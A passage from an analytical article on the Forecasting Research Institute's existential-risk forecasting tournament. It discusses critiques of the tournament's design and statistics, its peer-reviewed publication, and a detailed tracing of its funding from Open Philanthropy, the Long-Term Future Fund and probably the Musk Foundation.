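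A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the report objected that the scientists who agreed to take part may be unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments that AI will kill everyone. Superforecasters already enjoy forecasting tournaments, the commenter argued, but it is odd for a busy scientist to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world. The commenter took the experts' high dropout rate as a sign of how unnatural the exercise was for them, though busy schedules would explain it equally well.

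The commenter suggested giving everyone a personality test and recruiting a third group of academics from unrelated fields, who would commit just as much time. If they also predicted high risks, that would suggest the tournament attracts worriers whatever their expertise. This group would be a much better comparison than the tournament's survey of the public, because answering a survey takes little commitment.

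The report had already conceded part of this in an appendix, which warns that the people who signed up do not necessarily represent the experts in their fields. The report also shows the forecasts of specialists in each risk separately from those of other experts. This is useful, but it groups people by subject, not by their ties to effective altruism. The commenter also complained that the appendix did not explain how the participants might differ from other experts, and expected most readers to forget the warning.

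There is some evidence that the experts weren't just repeating the movement's views. Another commenter pointed out that the nuclear specialists' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%. Ord, whose book is popular among effective altruists, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%, even though that category is broader than extinction and his estimate covered 20 more years. But there were only about a dozen nuclear specialists, and they may have had fewer ties to the movement than the AI experts.

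The superforecasters may not represent the best forecasters either. A third commenter noted that Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Samotsvety, a forecasting team, had done especially well in a public contest and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was very small.

These objections make it hard to conclude from the XPT that AI researchers in general put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, but they don't show that the experts' estimates were too high.

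### Publication and review

FRI released the report in July 2023 as a working paper of more than 750 pages. The Unjournal published two anonymous reviews, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on July 29, 2024, and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on August 1. According to *Deep Analysis*, the reviewers' concerns included the choice of experts, the effect of dropouts, the lack of training and the report's statistics. The complaint about training is odd, given what the appeal had promised. The authors did not reply in writing.

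One statistical complaint was that the report's confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly. They came from bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the participants' answers and checking how much the median changes. For the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk, the upper end of the interval was only about twice the lower end. This doesn't show that the superforecasters knew the risk to within a factor of two, because the interval leaves out each person's own uncertainty, and resampling the same participants can't reveal whether the wrong people signed up.

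The reviewers also asked how best to get people to estimate very rare events. When FRI surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if it asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker in the tournament, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters on AI.

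Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs, Hickman and Tetlock published the 18-page peer-reviewed version in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. They acknowledged in the abstract that there are limits to what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

*Deep Analysis* found that the article had better provisions for sharing data than the report, but no new statistical tests and less about dropouts. It also found that the article added a comparison with the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The XPT did not require anonymity after the first stage. According to the article, this "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds in private. Some participants, though, had wanted less anonymity.

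The Unjournal's reviews may have prompted some of these changes, but the journal's own referees are a more likely cause. *Deep Analysis* estimates that the journal accepted the article around November 2024, only three months after the reviews came out.

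## Who paid for the tournament, and who paid for the institute?

The known money for the XPT came from the Long-Term Future Fund and from an unnamed donor, probably the Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's charity. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded Tetlock's research before the tournament and has paid for most of FRI's work since.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
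| March 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | Tetlock's work on forecasting |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $1,550,000 | A system to improve group reasoning (includes $250,000 added in 2019) |
| 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 | The tournament |
| Unknown | Unnamed donor | $372,000 | The tournament |
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $275,000 | Planning "a possible large-scale forecasting tournament" |
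| December 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $6,305,675 | FRI's research, over three years |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $75,000 | Prize for FRI's report on the tournament |
| October 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $358,850 | Forecasts about tests for dangerous AI abilities |
| October 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1,071,000 | A panel of AI experts, over two years |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $10,080,000 | FRI's research, over three years |

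### Before the tournament

In December 2015, Tetlock tweeted about the "Alpha Pundit Challenge", a plan to turn pundits' vague predictions into numerical ones. Open Philanthropy's staff saw the tweet and wrote to ask about his funding. This led to its first grant to support his work, $500,000 that he could spend on any of his forecasting research, which is described in *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*. He already had $200,000 from another funder.

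Open Philanthropy called the grant speculative. Its staff worried that Tetlock had little time for new projects and that nobody involved had much experience running large public ones. They also forecast a 50% chance that the challenge would convert at least five more predictions by the end of 2016.

The next grant was three times as large. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock’s “Making Conversations Smarter, Faster” Forecasting Project* (2017) describes a system that would reward people for sound contributions to a policy debate or a forecast. Tetlock, Mellers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman were to lead the work. They also hoped to find "super analysts", people unusually good at telling strong arguments from weak ones. The XPT's bonuses for persuasive explanations had a similar aim, though it is unclear whether the tournament used anything from this project.

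Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, helped pay for the paper that set out the tournament's design. It first assessed the research in November 2020, according to its *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk*. When it looked again after the paper came out, Tetlock said that other funders had also contributed and that his team could use more money.

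### The tournament's $572,000

Tetlock, Karger and Atanasov asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $572,000. Bergal and colleagues report that the Fund paid $200,000 and "another donor" covered the remaining $372,000. The $200,000 grant was the largest of the 18 in that round and about a fifth of the round's total.

The Fund passes on other people's money, so the original donors are hard to trace. It had recently received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long supported work on existential risk. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues also report in *December 2021* that the Fund applied to larger institutional funders in the second half of the year and received two large grants.

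Bergal made the grant to get more credible forecasts, and she expected the credibility to come from the organizers' backgrounds, especially Tetlock's. That makes sense for a funder that wants outsiders to take existential risk seriously. But Tetlock built his reputation on short-run questions, so his name could make forecasts for 2100 look better supported than they are.

The $572,000 was a request based on the 2021 plan, and the tournament's full cost is unknown. If all 169 participants received the advertised minimum of $2,000, their pay would total $338,000, or 59% of the request. If only the 111 who completed every stage received it, the total would be $222,000. Neither figure includes bonuses, staff, software or the $20,000 in prizes for people who filled in the sign-up form.

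Paying every participant the advertised maximum of $10,000 would have cost $1.69 million. So either most participants earned far less, or the tournament cost far more than the organizers had requested. The number of questions also roughly doubled, which probably added to the work.

### Was the Musk Foundation the other donor?

In its 2023 report, FRI thanks the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund for their support. The Fund's account mentions only one other donor, so the Musk Foundation probably gave the $372,000. The subject would have suited the foundation, whose stated interests include safe AI.

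American private foundations have to list their grants on their tax returns. The Musk Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2023 lists no grant to the University of Pennsylvania, FRI or any other forecasting group. For 2022, GrantExec's *Musk Foundation* lists the 20 largest of 31 grants, and none went to Penn or a forecasting group. (GrantExec labels the list 2023, but the number of grants and their total match the 2022 figures in Grantable's *Musk Foundation*.) The smallest of the 20 was $100,000, so a single payment of $372,000 would have been on the list.

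That leaves 2021, which is also the most likely year because the Long-Term Future Fund made its own grant then. The Musk Foundation made 42 grants totaling $159.9 million that year, and the list of those grants is the best place to confirm this.

Even that list might not settle the question, because the Musk Foundation gave $36.1 million in 2022 and $25 million in 2023 to Fidelity Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into such a fund and later recommends which charities should get it. Those charities do not appear on the foundation's return. In 2023 the foundation confirmed on its return that it had given to a donor-advised fund over which it, or someone closely connected to it, had advisory privileges.

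It is therefore safe to say that the Musk Foundation supported the tournament, but the amount is a guess.

### Did Open Philanthropy pay for any of it?

Open Philanthropy's staff have twice denied that it funded the tournament. While the organizers were recruiting in 2022, Muehlhauser wrote that the tournament "wasn't funded by Open Philanthropy". Schukraft (2023) wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, "We did not provide any funding specifically for the XPT".

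The planning grant of October 2021 complicates these statements. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* describes a $275,000 grant for a team led by Tetlock to plan a tournament in detail. The purpose was to learn how to get accurate forecasts about "distant and sometimes hard-to-define events". This sounds a lot like the XPT, which began eight months later.

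However, the organizers already had a proposal for the XPT by then, and the Long-Term Future Fund had agreed to support it. The planning grant may have been for a bigger, later tournament. Muehlhauser said in 2022 that he expected to fund later forecasting work on existential risk, ideally informed by the XPT. When Open Philanthropy announced its first large grants to FRI, it described them as following the planning grant.

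If two tournaments were being planned, many of the same people were probably planning both, so the money likely helped the XPT at least indirectly. Schukraft's use of "specifically" is consistent with this. Muehlhauser's statement lacks that qualifier, but it is still accurate if planning does not count as part of the tournament. The fairest summary is that Open Philanthropy did not pay for the XPT but did support the team behind it.

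FRI did not pay for the tournament either. According to Grantable, which draws on the institute's tax returns, FRI took in $5,352,800 in 2022 and spent $320.

Open Philanthropy probably did help pay for the report on the tournament. Much of the analysis and writing must have been done between the end of the tournament and July 2023, and by then FRI was funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. Two months after the report came out, Open Philanthropy also awarded it the $75,000 prize, which may have added to the confusion.

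### The institute's money

The first two grants to FRI, from December 2022, supported research on forecasting as a way to improve public policy and reduce existential risk. They also paid for a new forecasting platform. Open Philanthropy last updated the amount in June 2023, and later reported it as about $6.3 million.

The three smallest known grants are not in the table:

- Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 to bring together people who disagreed about the risk from AI. This appears to be the 22-person project that Karger described.
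- Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 for a test of how well language models forecast, which FRI would build with the lab of the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt.
- Open Philanthropy gave $60,000 to analyze accuracy in large forecasting competitions.

The two grants of October 2024 were also for work on AI. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Tripwire Capability Evaluations* describes a project to define and forecast tests of "tripwire" capabilities, which would signal that an AI system had become dangerous. The other grant, from Open Philanthropy, funded a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects.

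The largest award came in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists two grants totaling $10,080,000 over three years. Good Ventures' page of the same title lists the same award, because Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provides most of the money that Open Philanthropy recommends. The money is for estimating existential risks, finding early warning signs and studying the methodological problems that make such forecasts difficult.

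Open Philanthropy's known awards to FRI total about $18.2 million, about 90% of which came from the general grants of 2022 and 2025.

FRI clearly got little of its early funding from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Its revenue was $235,026 in 2023 and $3,099,314 in 2024, which brings the total for its first three tax years to about $8.7 million. The Open Philanthropy awards in the table for those years add up to $7.8 million, or 90% of the total. This share is a rough estimate, since FRI may have recorded part of a multi-year grant in a later year.

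FRI's dependence has probably grown since. The 2025 award averages $3.36 million a year, and the institute spent $2.29 million in 2024.

### Did the funders influence the results?

The tournament's results don't fit well with the suspicion that its organizers had a reason to report frightening numbers because its known funders cared about existential risk. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while Ord's book had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%.

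Open Philanthropy also rewarded work that challenged its views. In March 2023 it launched a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest drew 135 entries. FRI's $75,000 was a separate award, 50% larger than each of the contest's two first prizes. Schukraft called the XPT's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Some of the contest winners also argued that the danger was smaller than many people feared. One put the chance that AI systems would be deceptive by default at less than 1%.

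The prize is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was open-minded, because it was only about 1% of what the funder had already promised FRI. The 2025 award is better evidence, because it came well after the report, was larger than the first award and was for similar research. A funder that wanted only agreement would have been unlikely to renew its support on that scale.

The timing is more awkward, because FRI wrote up the tournament while it depended on a funder whose views the results challenged. That would have given it a reason to play down the superforecasters' low estimates. It evidently didn't, since the report presented them prominently beside the experts' higher ones.

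Funders can influence the choice of questions more easily than the answers, as the omission of engineered pathogens showed. Four of the five smaller research grants made after the tournament came from Open Philanthropy's program on AI risk and total about $1.7 million. FRI can still use its general grants to study nuclear war or climate change, but the extra money has mostly been for AI. The public will therefore probably get many more careful forecasts about AI than about other dangers, regardless of which danger is worse.

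The funders were also connected, since Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy while she chaired the Long-Term Future Fund. She wrote that her views were her own, and that a grant from the Fund did not make one from Open Philanthropy more likely. Muehlhauser, who endorsed the XPT, had also investigated the 2017 grant to Penn. None of this is improper, but the people who judged whether the research was promising belonged to a small circle.

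### Is forecasting research worth the money?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy saw a reasonable chance that its first grant to Tetlock would have little effect, either because the projects came to nothing or because someone else would have paid for them. Its example of moderate success was the effect of Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight on how people analyze presidential elections. In its best case, people would routinely check policy claims against the best available forecasts.

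In 2020, Founders Pledge thought the research would most likely fail to produce any usable tools for forecasting global catastrophes. It recommended the work anyway as "hits-based" giving, in which a few great successes are supposed to make up for many failures.

Its second assessment was more favorable, partly because governments had become interested. Britain had launched a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar, and in September 2021 a senior US intelligence official announced plans for a new American one. Founders Pledge decided that Tetlock still needed charitable money despite this interest, because the governments were using his older methods and he was working on new ones.

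It also no longer thought the research's value depended on predicting the distant future, since forecasts a few months ahead could help officials choose between policies, for example during a pandemic. Charities could use the same methods to estimate how much their grants reduced long-term risks.

This is a more defensible case for forecasting research, but a weaker one for a tournament about extinction by 2100. The assessment was also not fully independent, because its author had co-written a report on putting forecasting into practice and helped organize a conference on the subject. Founders Pledge acknowledged that others had criticized the superforecasting research program and that Tetlock, Mellers and Yunzi Lu had replied, but it did not explain the critics' arguments.

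Suppose FRI's forecasts guided a single funder that spends $100 million a year on reducing existential risk. To justify $3.36 million a year, the forecasts would have to make that spending about 3.4% more effective. This is not a high bar, and it would be lower if several funders used the same forecasts. But the forecasts have to change decisions, and Schukraft praised the XPT but did not report that it had changed any of Open Philanthropy's.
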